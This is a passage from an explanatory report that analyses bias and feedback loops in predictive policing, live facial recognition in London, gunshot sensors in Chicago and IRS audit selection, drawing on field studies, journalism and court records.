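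The models also differ on whether adding officers prevents runaway feedback. In the urn model, it does not do so by itself, because each area's new records still depend on its share of officers. In the Baltimore simulation, detection saturates, with four officers already detecting 94% of a neighbourhood's crimes, so a fifth can add only three percentage points. A force with enough officers to detect nearly all crime in every area would produce accurate records. Most forces have far fewer, and when software sends extra patrols only to the few squares with the highest predicted crime, a tiny lead can decide which areas get all of them.

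### From excess patrols to wrongful flags

None of the simulations includes an innocent person whom an officer stops, searches or arrests by mistake. Every ball added to the urn represents a real crime. Lum and Isaac, Chapman and colleagues, and Semsar and colleagues measure where police go or what they record. Their models show excess patrols, and so extra exposure, but estimating the resulting errors against innocent people requires a further assumption about how often officers make mistakes.

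If areas A and B from the earlier example, with crime rates of 0.3 and 0.6, have equal populations and each day of patrolling produces one wrongful stop, then patrolling in proportion to crime would produce about 122 wrongful stops a year in A and 243 in B. The feedback loop changes these to 98 and 267, so an innocent resident of B bears 2.7 times the burden of one in A, compared with twice the burden without the loop. The correction by Ensign and colleagues would remove only the increase from 2 to 2.7, because the twofold gap comes from patrolling in proportion to crime.

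Mistakes alone can also sustain a loop. Suppose there is no crime in either area, but on one visit in ten the officer wrongly records an innocent person as an offender. Each false positive adds a ball, so the urn behaves exactly as it does when both areas have a 10% crime rate. A starting record of 60 to 40 will probably leave A with most of the patrols permanently. The correction would restore an even split, but if officers made twice as many mistakes per visit in one area, the correction would send that area two-thirds of the patrols.

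## Field evidence from policing

The simulations assume that officers go where the software sends them and that whatever they find goes back into its records. Real officers may ignore the software, deter crime by turning up, or stop people without recording it. Studies of real forces are therefore harder to interpret, but they test whether those assumptions hold.

### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department ran a randomised trial of the aftershock model behind PredPol. Every day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately predicted which 20 boxes in a division, each 500 by 500 feet, would have the most burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw decided which set of boxes the patrols received. Officers were told to patrol the boxes in any spare time, and did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst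 had chosen them.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* that, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the trial's records to examine whether the algorithm changed whom police arrested. The table adds up their counts for the three divisions, with the counts from one division's 70 algorithm days scaled up to match its 82 analyst days.

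| | Analysts' days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests anywhere in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Of these: Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Of these: Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Of these: white people | 20 | 32 |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

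Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled in all three divisions, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose busier places. Arrests per crime were about level in North Hollywood and Southwest, and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues treat this as the fair comparison, and it suggests that officers were no quicker to make arrests in the algorithm's boxes. But arrests per crime, like rates per check, don't show how often people were exposed to police, and innocent people in the algorithm's boxes probably met officers more often.

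The trial found no effect on the ethnic mix of arrests, but it could easily have missed one. Boxes accounted for only 3% of all arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's. Even if all 157 extra arrests in the boxes had been of Black people, the Black share of arrests across the divisions would have risen by less than two percentage points, which the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting. Within divisions, the ratio of Black to white arrests inside the boxes was about 1.6 times as high on the algorithm's days as on the analysts'. But the number of arrests there was small, so the data are compatible with anything from a ratio a quarter lower to one three and a half times as high.

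#### What the design leaves out

On control days, officers also had 20 boxes to visit, picked by analysts whose choices may reflect the same history as the algorithm's. The trial can therefore show whether the software was worse than a human analyst, but not whether either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and about 24,000 (1.6%) end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that the algorithm increased stops without increasing arrests, because the share of contacts ending in arrest would have had to fall only on days when police used the algorithm. But extra stops of innocent people would lower that share. If 1,000 contacts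 lead to 16 arrests and officers stop another 500 people who have done nothing, there are still 16 arrests.

A slow feedback loop would not appear in the results either. The trial switched between maps day by day, so a crime recorded on one of the algorithm's days was in the files when the analyst drew up a map the next morning. Any loop would have affected both kinds of day and cancelled out in the comparison. A loop was also unlikely because the trial used data on burglaries and car thefts, most of which are reported by victims.

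Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the outcome as co-founders and directors of PredPol, which the published article discloses. But Brantingham and colleagues published their counts in enough detail for anyone to redo the sums, and they were careful about the scope of their conclusion. They warn that pessimism may be warranted if a force feeds the software arrests, personal information, or offences that officers have discretion over. They also ask whether police would be negligent to ignore an accurate forecast for fear of possible bias.

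### What PredPol's customers received

In 2021 journalists from Gizmodo and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined predictions that PredPol had sent to police. They had found the predictions on an unprotected server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) presents the results, which cover more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021.

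The journalists matched each prediction box to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by their number of predictions. They then compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% of block groups with those of the whole jurisdiction. The Markup reports that in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. In 27, they had a higher proportion of households earning under $45,000. In 28, the least-targeted areas had a higher proportion of white residents.

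The pattern was widespread but usually moderate. In the typical jurisdiction, an area's predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with its Black population, 0.14 with its Latino population and −0.26 with its white population, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Some places were far more extreme. One block group of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in nearly two years, or about 19 a day. The company said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

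PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the analysis erroneous and incomplete, partly because the server also held test reports for departments that had stopped using the software. The journalists had already removed predictions outside the dates when each department was a customer. MacDonald also said that the software holds no demographic data, and that some areas had more boxes because residents there reported more crime. The analysis cannot refute that explanation, because it has no independent measure of crime. It shows that the software recommended heavier policing, and so more exposure, for some groups, but not how much of the difference reflected real crime.

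Differences in crime reporting might account for part of it, as they did in the simulation of Bogotá. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes to the police than white and richer victims.

PredPol's usual defence, which it gave in response to the Oakland simulation, was that its software did not use drug offences. MacDonald said the company advised customers against including them. The journalists found that some customers still included these offences, which are among those most likely to create a feedback loop. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug offences, and police there arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people.

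The company's founders had also studied the problem. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues accept that a model like PredPol's can amplify biased arrests. Their 2018 study estimated that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino residents of Indianapolis up to 400% more than white residents, according to The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021). The researchers proposed a fairer version that was less accurate, though possibly still more accurate than human analysts. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

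#### Whether officers followed the boxes

A prediction exposes people to scrutiny only if an officer acts on it. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in an area were no more common when PredPol had predicted a crime there. The Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations, but more than an hour at some.

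Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only customer that supplied enough patrol data for detailed analysis. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions made for the town between February and December 2018. Officers visited 129 of the predicted locations during the relevant shift, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. This made Plainfield useful for testing the predictions' accuracy, because patrols had little chance to deter the predicted crimes.

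Of the 23,631 predictions that no officer visited, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary. These rates are low partly because the software issued so many predictions. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the relevant types, so even if a separate prediction had matched each of them, only 1.4% of predictions would have been right. A better measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10%. The journalists judged this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

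Plainfield's records can't show how often a wrong prediction would lead an officer to stop someone innocent, because its officers hardly used the software.

#### Police use since 2023

PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to its own patrol software, Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. It had acquired HunchLab, PredPol's rival, in 2018. Of the 13 agencies that answered the journalists in 2021, 11 had already stopped using PredPol.

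The product behind most of this research was already being phased out in 2023. The number of forces that used crime forecasts in 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish, because forecasting had become an optional part of broader software for managing patrols. San Ramon, California, for example, subscribed to Geolitica's cheapest tier, which did not include automated predictions, so counting a vendor's customers would overstate the number of forces using forecasts.

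The forecasts were also changing. Geolitica and SoundThinking both advertised that their products could include elements of risk terrain modelling, which combines crime records with information about land use, such as where vacant lots are. Patrols don't change land use, so that information can't create a feedback loop in the forecasts, but crime records still can.

### People who never enter the record

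Police usually record a person only after stopping them, so records of stops leave out people officers saw but did not stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that this can hide discrimination even after a researcher adjusts for every relevant difference between the people in the records.

Suppose that officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, and that the two groups behave identically. In each group, 50 people are doing something serious, and the officers stop all of them. Many others are doing something trivial, such as loitering, and for this the officers stop 50 white and 150 Black people. They use force in 40% of serious stops and 10% of trivial ones, regardless of race.

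| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for something serious | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped for something trivial | 50 | 150 |
| Uses of force | 25 | 35 |
| Uses of force per 100 stops | 25 | 17.5 |
| Uses of force per 1,000 people seen | 25 | 35 |

Officers use force on 40% more Black people than white people, and 10 of the 35 uses of force against Black people would not have happened if the person had been white. But the police database contains only the stops, and a researcher who compares them will conclude that officers are harsher towards white people. The extra stops of Black people for trivial reasons hide the discrimination because they add many mild encounters to the total for Black people.

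Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, in which officers used force on Black and Hispanic people about 780,000 times. The usual comparison among stopped people implied that 10% of those uses of force were discriminatory. After correcting for bias in whom officers stopped, Knox and colleagues put the figure at 39%. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) also reanalysed the New York data and found that ignoring this bias can severely understate the risk of force for minorities.

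The correction depends on what share of stops of Black people were discriminatory, which the records can't show directly. Knox and colleagues used an estimate of 32% from earlier research that compared stops with previous arrests. A second method gave a similar figure. Stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for stops of comparable Black people. If the stops of Black people that would have happened regardless of race also turned up evidence 3.8% of the time, they could make up at most 66% of the total (2.5 divided by 3.8), so at least 34% were discriminatory.

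Other assumptions are harder to check. One is that officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if the person had been Black. Another is that the recorded details, such as time and place, capture every other relevant difference between encounters, and nobody can test that without data on the people officers did not stop. The 39% is therefore much less certain than a direct count would be. In *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo also corrected a coding error that had put the share of discriminatory stops at 35% instead of 32% in one set of estimates for Black people. The correction changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

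The method compares people whom officers meet in the same places, so it does not detect any discrimination in where a force sends its officers. Knox and colleagues point out that deployment could produce biased policing even if officers treated everyone they met identically.

Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured police deployment directly in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, using anonymised phone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. At that rate, a neighbourhood where 60% of residents are Black would get about 18% more police time than one where 10% are. The disparity remained after the researchers accounted for density, socioeconomic conditions and crime-driven demand for policing.

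An 18% difference in officers' time is much smaller than the fourfold difference in plate readers in Virginia. But time is only one part of exposure, since officers can spend equal hours in two places and stop far more people in one of them. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to record every passing car, or a random sample, and matching the cars to records of traffic stops. This would give researchers the missing denominator for stop rates, but it would also increase surveillance.

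### The search for a feedback loop

A feedback loop occurs only if patrols change the records and the software then responds to that change. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured the effect of patrols on the records in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol.

On 20 November 2019 the police there added home and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used to choose its boxes. Officers then received the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes chosen by the old method afterwards, which no officer saw. Both sets had similar predicted crime, so a difference between them should reflect the patrols. This is a better control than the Los Angeles trial had, because nobody was directing officers to the unseen boxes.

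Receiving a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no evidence that crime moved to the surrounding area. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime because police arrested fewer white people, and for traffic incidents apparently because they arrested more Black people. The Los Angeles comparison could not have detected a change that came with both the analysts' boxes and the algorithm's.

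Jabri concludes that the direction of a feedback loop depends on which crimes the software counts. This jurisdiction's software counted assaults, robberies, thefts and reports of shots fired. If patrols reduce those crimes, the software will tend to send officers elsewhere, the opposite of the runaway feedback in the simulations. If the software had counted traffic offences, a visit would have added records and drawn officers back. Some PredPol customers did use it that way. Many of Piscataway's predictions, for example, were for drink-driving and other traffic offences.

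No field study appears to have measured the second half of the loop, in which those altered records change later patrols. A direct test would have to assign whole neighbourhoods to the software or to ordinary patrols for a year or more, and keep the two groups' records separate so that crimes found in one group did not influence patrols in the other. It would also need a measure of crime that does not come from the police, such as a victim survey, to show whether patrols were drifting away from where crime happens.

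## Records of systems that scan or select people

Organisations that run automated checks on the public usually publish only counts, such as scans, alerts and arrests. Unlike the simulations, these counts describe real people, but they often leave out information needed to interpret them. London's police count the faces their cameras scan, but the count doesn't show whose faces they are. Chicago's police know who lives near their gunshot sensors but not how many of the alerts were wrong. For American tax audits, researchers have had both a full count and a measure of actual noncompliance.

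### Ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police mount their facial recognition cameras on vans. If a face's similarity to a photograph on the watchlist passes a set threshold, the software alerts officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025 records 203 deployments, 3,147,436 faces scanned and 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests over the same period, none of them after a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes.

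The cameras produced one false alert for every 315,000 faces scanned. Someone who walked past them once a week would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert in a year, so the burden is light even for people scanned often.

It is much harder to say whether that burden is distributed fairly. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, but the people who walk past the cameras are not a random sample of Londoners. The table shows what the 10 false alerts would imply if Black people made up different shares of the faces scanned.

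| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more Black people among the 10, if error rates are equal | False alerts for Black people | False alerts for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 4 in a million | 1 in 53,000 scans | 1 in 1,360,000 scans |
| 40% | 1.2% | 1 in 157,000 scans | 1 in 944,000 scans |
| 60% | 17% | 1 in 236,000 scans | 1 in 629,000 scans |

If the faces scanned matched London's population, chance could not plausibly explain the result, and the software would be making about 26 times as many mistakes per scan on Black people as on other people. If 60% of the faces belonged to Black people, the result would be unremarkable. Without knowing who was scanned, nobody can tell from the count of 10 whether the result reflects heavier exposure or a higher error rate per scan.

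The police do not know the ethnicity of the people scanned, for the good reason that the software deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match and blurs their faces in the footage officers see. To find out, someone would have to stand beside the van and estimate the ethnicity of a sample of passers-by, which would be crude but much better than nothing.

The force acknowledged that eight of the 10 false alerts were on Black people, but said the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether they are significant depends on the comparison. Eight out of 10 would be significant under a conventional test unless about half or more of the faces scanned were Black. The force could also have compared the false alerts with all 2,077 alerts. If half of those were on Black people, the chance of eight or more would be 5.5%, just short of significance.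 But that test measures how reliable an alert is once it has happened, and leaves out whether Black people set off too many alerts.

Ten errors are also too few to show that the rates are equal. Even if 60% of the faces belonged to Black people, the data would be compatible with a false alert rate for Black people between half and about 26 times the rate for other people.

### What the laboratory tested

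The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software in 2023. The High Court judgment on the force's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), gives the main results. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged 1 person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on facial recognition, told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender.

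At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the software made more mistakes, and significantly more of them were on Black people than on Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. Professor Pete Fussey, who has advised the UK government and the UN on police facial recognition, argues that the laboratory's report does not support the force's claims that the software is unbiased.

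A more accurate system makes fewer errors, so it is harder to detect whether they fall unevenly. Suppose a laboratory sends 60,000 people past a camera, a third of them Black, and the software makes 10 mistakes. If its error rate were twice as high for Black people as for others, it would typically make about five of those mistakes on Black people. A conventional test would detect the imbalance only if there were at least seven, which would happen about one time in six. So when an imbalance is visible at 0.58 but not at 0.6, it may have disappeared, or there may be too few errors left to detect it.

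The police have raised the threshold since then, to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. In the part of 2024 before 11 September, when the current policy took effect, the software wrongly flagged about one face in 33,000, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. In the following year the rate of wrongly flagged faces was about nine times lower. The higher threshold probably caused much of the improvement, and it has made the system better for everyone who walks past. But the eight in 10 figure comes from this stricter setting, and it points in the same direction as the laboratory results at looser settings. Together they make a higher error rate for Black people a serious possibility, but only a larger test or a proper count of passers-by could settle the question.

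In April 2026, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, London's Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, relied on the laboratory's report in answering a critic of the cameras. But her office had also asked the government for national quality standards, with approved methods for testing reliability and bias.

### Who is on the watchlist

The ethnic mix of the watchlist is a third possible cause. An innocent person can set off an alert only by resembling someone on the list, and software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity, sex and age. If a list contains many young Black men, an innocent young Black man is more likely to be mistaken for one of them.

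Suppose that 40% of passers-by and half of the people on the watchlist are Black, and that the rest of each are split evenly between two other groups. The software confuses only people in the same group, and is equally likely to confuse any such pair. A Black passer-by has twice as many possible lookalikes on the watchlist as a passer-by from either other group, and is therefore twice as likely to set off a false alert. Black people would receive 57% of the false alerts on average, and in a set of 10 false alerts, they would receive eight or more about one time in eight.

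In that example, the software is equally accurate for every pair of faces, and the number of scans does not explain the gap. An auditor who compared false alerts per scan would find an error rate twice as high for Black people and might blame the algorithm. A laboratory test that used a watchlist with a different mix of people could miss the problem.

In South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, Big Brother Watch's investigations lead said that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. Finding the true mix would require a breakdown of each list by ethnicity, ideally with age and sex. Any imbalance may partly reflect who is wanted by the courts and partly whom the police arrested in the past, but the mathematics of false alerts is the same in either case.

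The watchlists are also very long compared with the number of people they help to find. Holgate and Farbey cite an analysis by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law. It covered 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, with watchlists of 13,419 to 19,199 people. On average, police positively identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or about nine at a typical deployment. The photographs of the roughly 15,500 others, whom police did not identify, only added to the chance that a passer-by would be mistakenly matched.

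In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved who he was with a photo of his passport on his phone. Any camera using the same list and threshold could easily have confused the brothers again. Thompson also volunteered on street patrols that try to keep young people out of violence, which could take him past the cameras more often than most Londoners.

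### Where the cameras go

*Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (London Assembly, 2025), a press release from the Green Party politician Zoë Garbett, counted 180 deployments in 2024, 92 of them in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average. These areas included Thornton Heath in Croydon (40.1% Black), Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%). A later report, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), makes a similar claim about areas with more Black, Asian or Mixed residents. South East Londoner reports that almost half of deployments in 2025 were in wards with above-average Black populations.

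Whether 92 of 180 deployments, or 51%, is high depends on how many areas have above-average Black populations. If half of London's wards did, the police would reach 92 or more about 40% of the time by choosing wards at random. But a few places with very large Black populations pull the average up, so probably fewer than half of all wards exceed it. If the true figure were 40%, random choice would produce 92 or more well under 1% of the time. This comparison still overstates the evidence, because the police return to the same places and so the deployments are not separate choices. The locations are also approximate, since Garbett's researchers worked from borough-level data and the police had not supplied anything more precise.

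The number of deployments is also a poor measure of the number of scans. Chiswick told the court that cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush recorded about 97 faces a minute on one day in November 2024, compared with about 9 a minute in Thornton Heath that September. At those rates, a five-hour deployment would produce about 29,000 scans at Westfield and about 2,600 in Thornton Heath. If most scans happen in busy shopping centres, Black people may make up a much smaller share of those scanned than they do in places like Thornton Heath. Even if every scan had taken place in Thornton Heath and passers-by had the same ethnic mix as residents, equal error rates would have produced eight or more out of 10 only about 1.2% of the time. Exposure alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the crowds differ a lot from the people who live nearby.

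For a resident, however, the number of deployments matters more than the total number of scans. Someone who shops in Thornton Heath every day may pass the cameras every time the van visits, while many of the people at Westfield will be there only once.

#### How a street becomes a hotspot

Most of the dispute about location concerns crime hotspots. The force's policy also allows cameras at protected sites, at public events where intelligence suggests a threat, and where police have intelligence that a wanted person will appear. To identify hotspots, the police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across and score each by the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days had a crime. The scores of neighbouring hexagons also count. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its local command unit,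 which covers a few boroughs.

Police rank hexagons within each London command unit, so every unit has some hotspots, and a street in a quiet borough can qualify with less crime than a street that fails in a busy one. The ranking alone therefore cannot send all the cameras to a few high-crime boroughs. Senior officers decide which units get the cameras when they consider bids, so much of any imbalance between boroughs must arise at that stage. Imbalance can also arise within a unit if its hotspots are in the neighbourhoods where more Black people live.

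A fair test would compare the residents of London as a whole, of all the hexagons that qualify as hotspots, and of the hexagons that received cameras. A difference between London and the hotspots would come from the definition of a hotspot and the crime records behind it. A difference between the hotspots and the camera sites would come from police decisions, and the force could not attribute it to crime alone.

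Politics also affects where police deploy these systems. South East Londoner reports that Islington had no deployments in 2025 because its council had voted in 2024 for the police to suspend them. Newham's council, in the most ethnically diverse borough in the country, voted unanimously for a suspension in 2023, but the police and the Home Office ignored the vote.

Garbett also suspected a feedback loop, asking what stops a place from remaining a hotspot simply because police make arrests there with the cameras (London Assembly, 2025). The loop is possible but probably weak. An arrest for an old offence does not add a new crime to the hexagon, although finding a drug or weapon during the stop might. The cameras led to 962 arrests over 203 deployments, or fewer than five per deployment, which is few compared with three years of ordinary crime reports. The risk would be higher if officers treated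 a productive deployment as a reason to return, and the policy does let them use "operational experience" to identify hotspots.

Fixed cameras change exposure more than any of this. Police tested them in Croydon in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past, with 173 arrests and one false alert. That total must count many people more than once, because a commuter who used the street during every operation would be counted 24 times. The force plans to use the technology in hotspots across the West End, where more of those scanned will be visitors.

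### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026. They accepted that police may use the cameras, but argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom over where to use them that it lacked the quality of law that human rights law requires.

The Court of Appeal had accepted a similar argument against South Wales Police in 2020, because that force's rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where cameras could go. Holgate and Farbey found that the London policy made both clear. It limits the purposes, the watchlists and the locations, and an authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. The court had to decide whether officers could act arbitrarily, and a clear rule can still cover a large area. Martin Utley, a mathematician instructed by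 the claimants, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London, and later 62% of its roads and paths. The police said that the parts of hotspots where they could actually place cameras made up 7.6% of London. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, since neither of his figures could show that the policy was arbitrary.

Holgate and Farbey did not really examine discrimination. They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could lack the quality of law, but found that the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. The claimants did not bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups, or argue that the cameras were disproportionate. The judgment lists 12 false alerts between January and October 2025 but does not give the ethnicity of the people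 involved. Nobody had directed the judges to the text of the laboratory's report, and they relied on Chiswick's description of it because nobody contested it. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) likewise concludes that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

In laboratory results quoted in the judgment, a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times the rate of false alerts at the same threshold. This is evidence against the judges' view that, as long as a watchlist can locate somebody, adding people with no link to the area causes innocent passers-by no more intrusion.

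In the 2020 appeal, the Court of Appeal held that a scan had a negligible effect on a person who was not on the list, and that the effect did not become weightier because many others were scanned too. It called this a matter of "judgment not multiplication". That is a reasonable view of a million people scanned once each, but it does not cover one person scanned hundreds of times, for whom the effects add up.

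Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* is a public fundraiser to take the case further. Thompson had already settled his own claim over the 2024 stop, and the police paid him as part of the agreement. An appeal on the same grounds would again concern the clarity of the policy, so it would be unlikely to show whether the cameras burden Black Londoners more. A claim under the equality duty, or a discrimination complaint with evidence about who was scanned, would test that better.

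### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

A gunshot detection system picks up loud bangs through microphones on rooftops and lamp-posts. Software works out where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Staff at the company that runs the system then listen to the recording. If they think it was gunfire, they alert the police, who send officers to the spot. The best-known product is SoundThinking's ShotSpotter.

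Chicago installed gunshot sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, which it chose for their gun violence. These districts also had the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents, according to the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation that studied the system in 2021. A firework there could bring armed officers looking for a gunman even if nobody called the police, which could not happen in the other ten districts. Even if the sensors had the same error rate everywhere they were installed, all of their false alarms would affect residents of those 12 districts.

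*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, nearly 100 a day. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, about 9%. At least 1,056 alerts led to an investigatory stop, in which officers detain someone on suspicion.

Some of the other 91% may also have been gunfire, since a shooter can pick up the cartridge cases or use a revolver, which keeps them. About 8,300 of the records had no outcome. The company has claimed an accuracy of 97%, but that figure relies on police customers to report the system's mistakes. Officers who find an empty street cannot know whether there was a shot, and they have little reason to report an error. The true rate lies somewhere in the wide range between the inspector general's figure, which counts no uncertain alerts as successes,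 and the company's, which counts few of them as failures.

New York's figures have the same weakness. The city comptroller's 2024 audit found that, of 940 gunshot alerts from June 2023, police had confirmed 13% as shootings, had been unable to confirm 82%, and had classed 5% as unfounded. A controlled test, in which police fire blanks and set off fireworks at known times, would show how often the software and its reviewers confuse the two, but not how often each neighbourhood produces sounds they mistake for gunfire, which also determines how many false alerts its residents get.

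The inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching a person there, an effect that a count of alerts does not capture. Sensors give a district a record of alerts, right and wrong, that makes its residents look more suspicious even when no alert has sounded. Districts without sensors have no such record, however much gunfire they have. This is the same detection bias seen in hospitals, but here the apparent difference between places becomes a reason to detain people.

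Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024), studied the system's effects by comparing Chicago districts that got it at different times. After a district adopted it, police took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent emergency calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive, and they were less likely to make an arrest. Officers were busy answering alerts, so false alerts also harmed victims of other crimes in the same districts.

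Supporters of the sensors point out that residents of those districts also suffer most of the shootings, and that many shootings go unreported. The extra police visits might be worth it if the sensors saved lives. Eric Piza and colleagues studied the sensors in Chicago and Kansas City. Police recovered more guns and ballistic evidence where they had sensors, but the researchers found no reduction in shootings. This weakens the case for the sensors, though they could still save lives by getting help to wounded people faster.

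Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. Sensor placement is similar elsewhere. Earlier that year, WIRED analysed a leaked list of more than 25,000 sensors, most of them in the United States, and reported that nearly 70% of residents in neighbourhoods with at least one sensor were Black or Latino. ShotSpotter's maker says it places sensors where gun violence is worst. The leaked list can't be used to test that explanation without a measure of gunfire in places that have no sensors.

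### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to score tax returns and choose which to audit. Nearly everyone files one return a year, so taxpayers are checked about equally often, unlike Londoners, some of whom are near cameras more than others. The IRS does not record race, and its software does not use it. If Black taxpayers are audited more often, unequal exposure to the software cannot be the reason.

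Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS audited around 780,000, or one in 190.

The result is a range because the researchers had to infer race. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from name and neighbourhood, and calculated the gap in two ways. To compare the two methods, suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have a 70% probability of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 10% probability. The agency audits 1% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% of the others, so the true ratio of the audit rates is 3.3.

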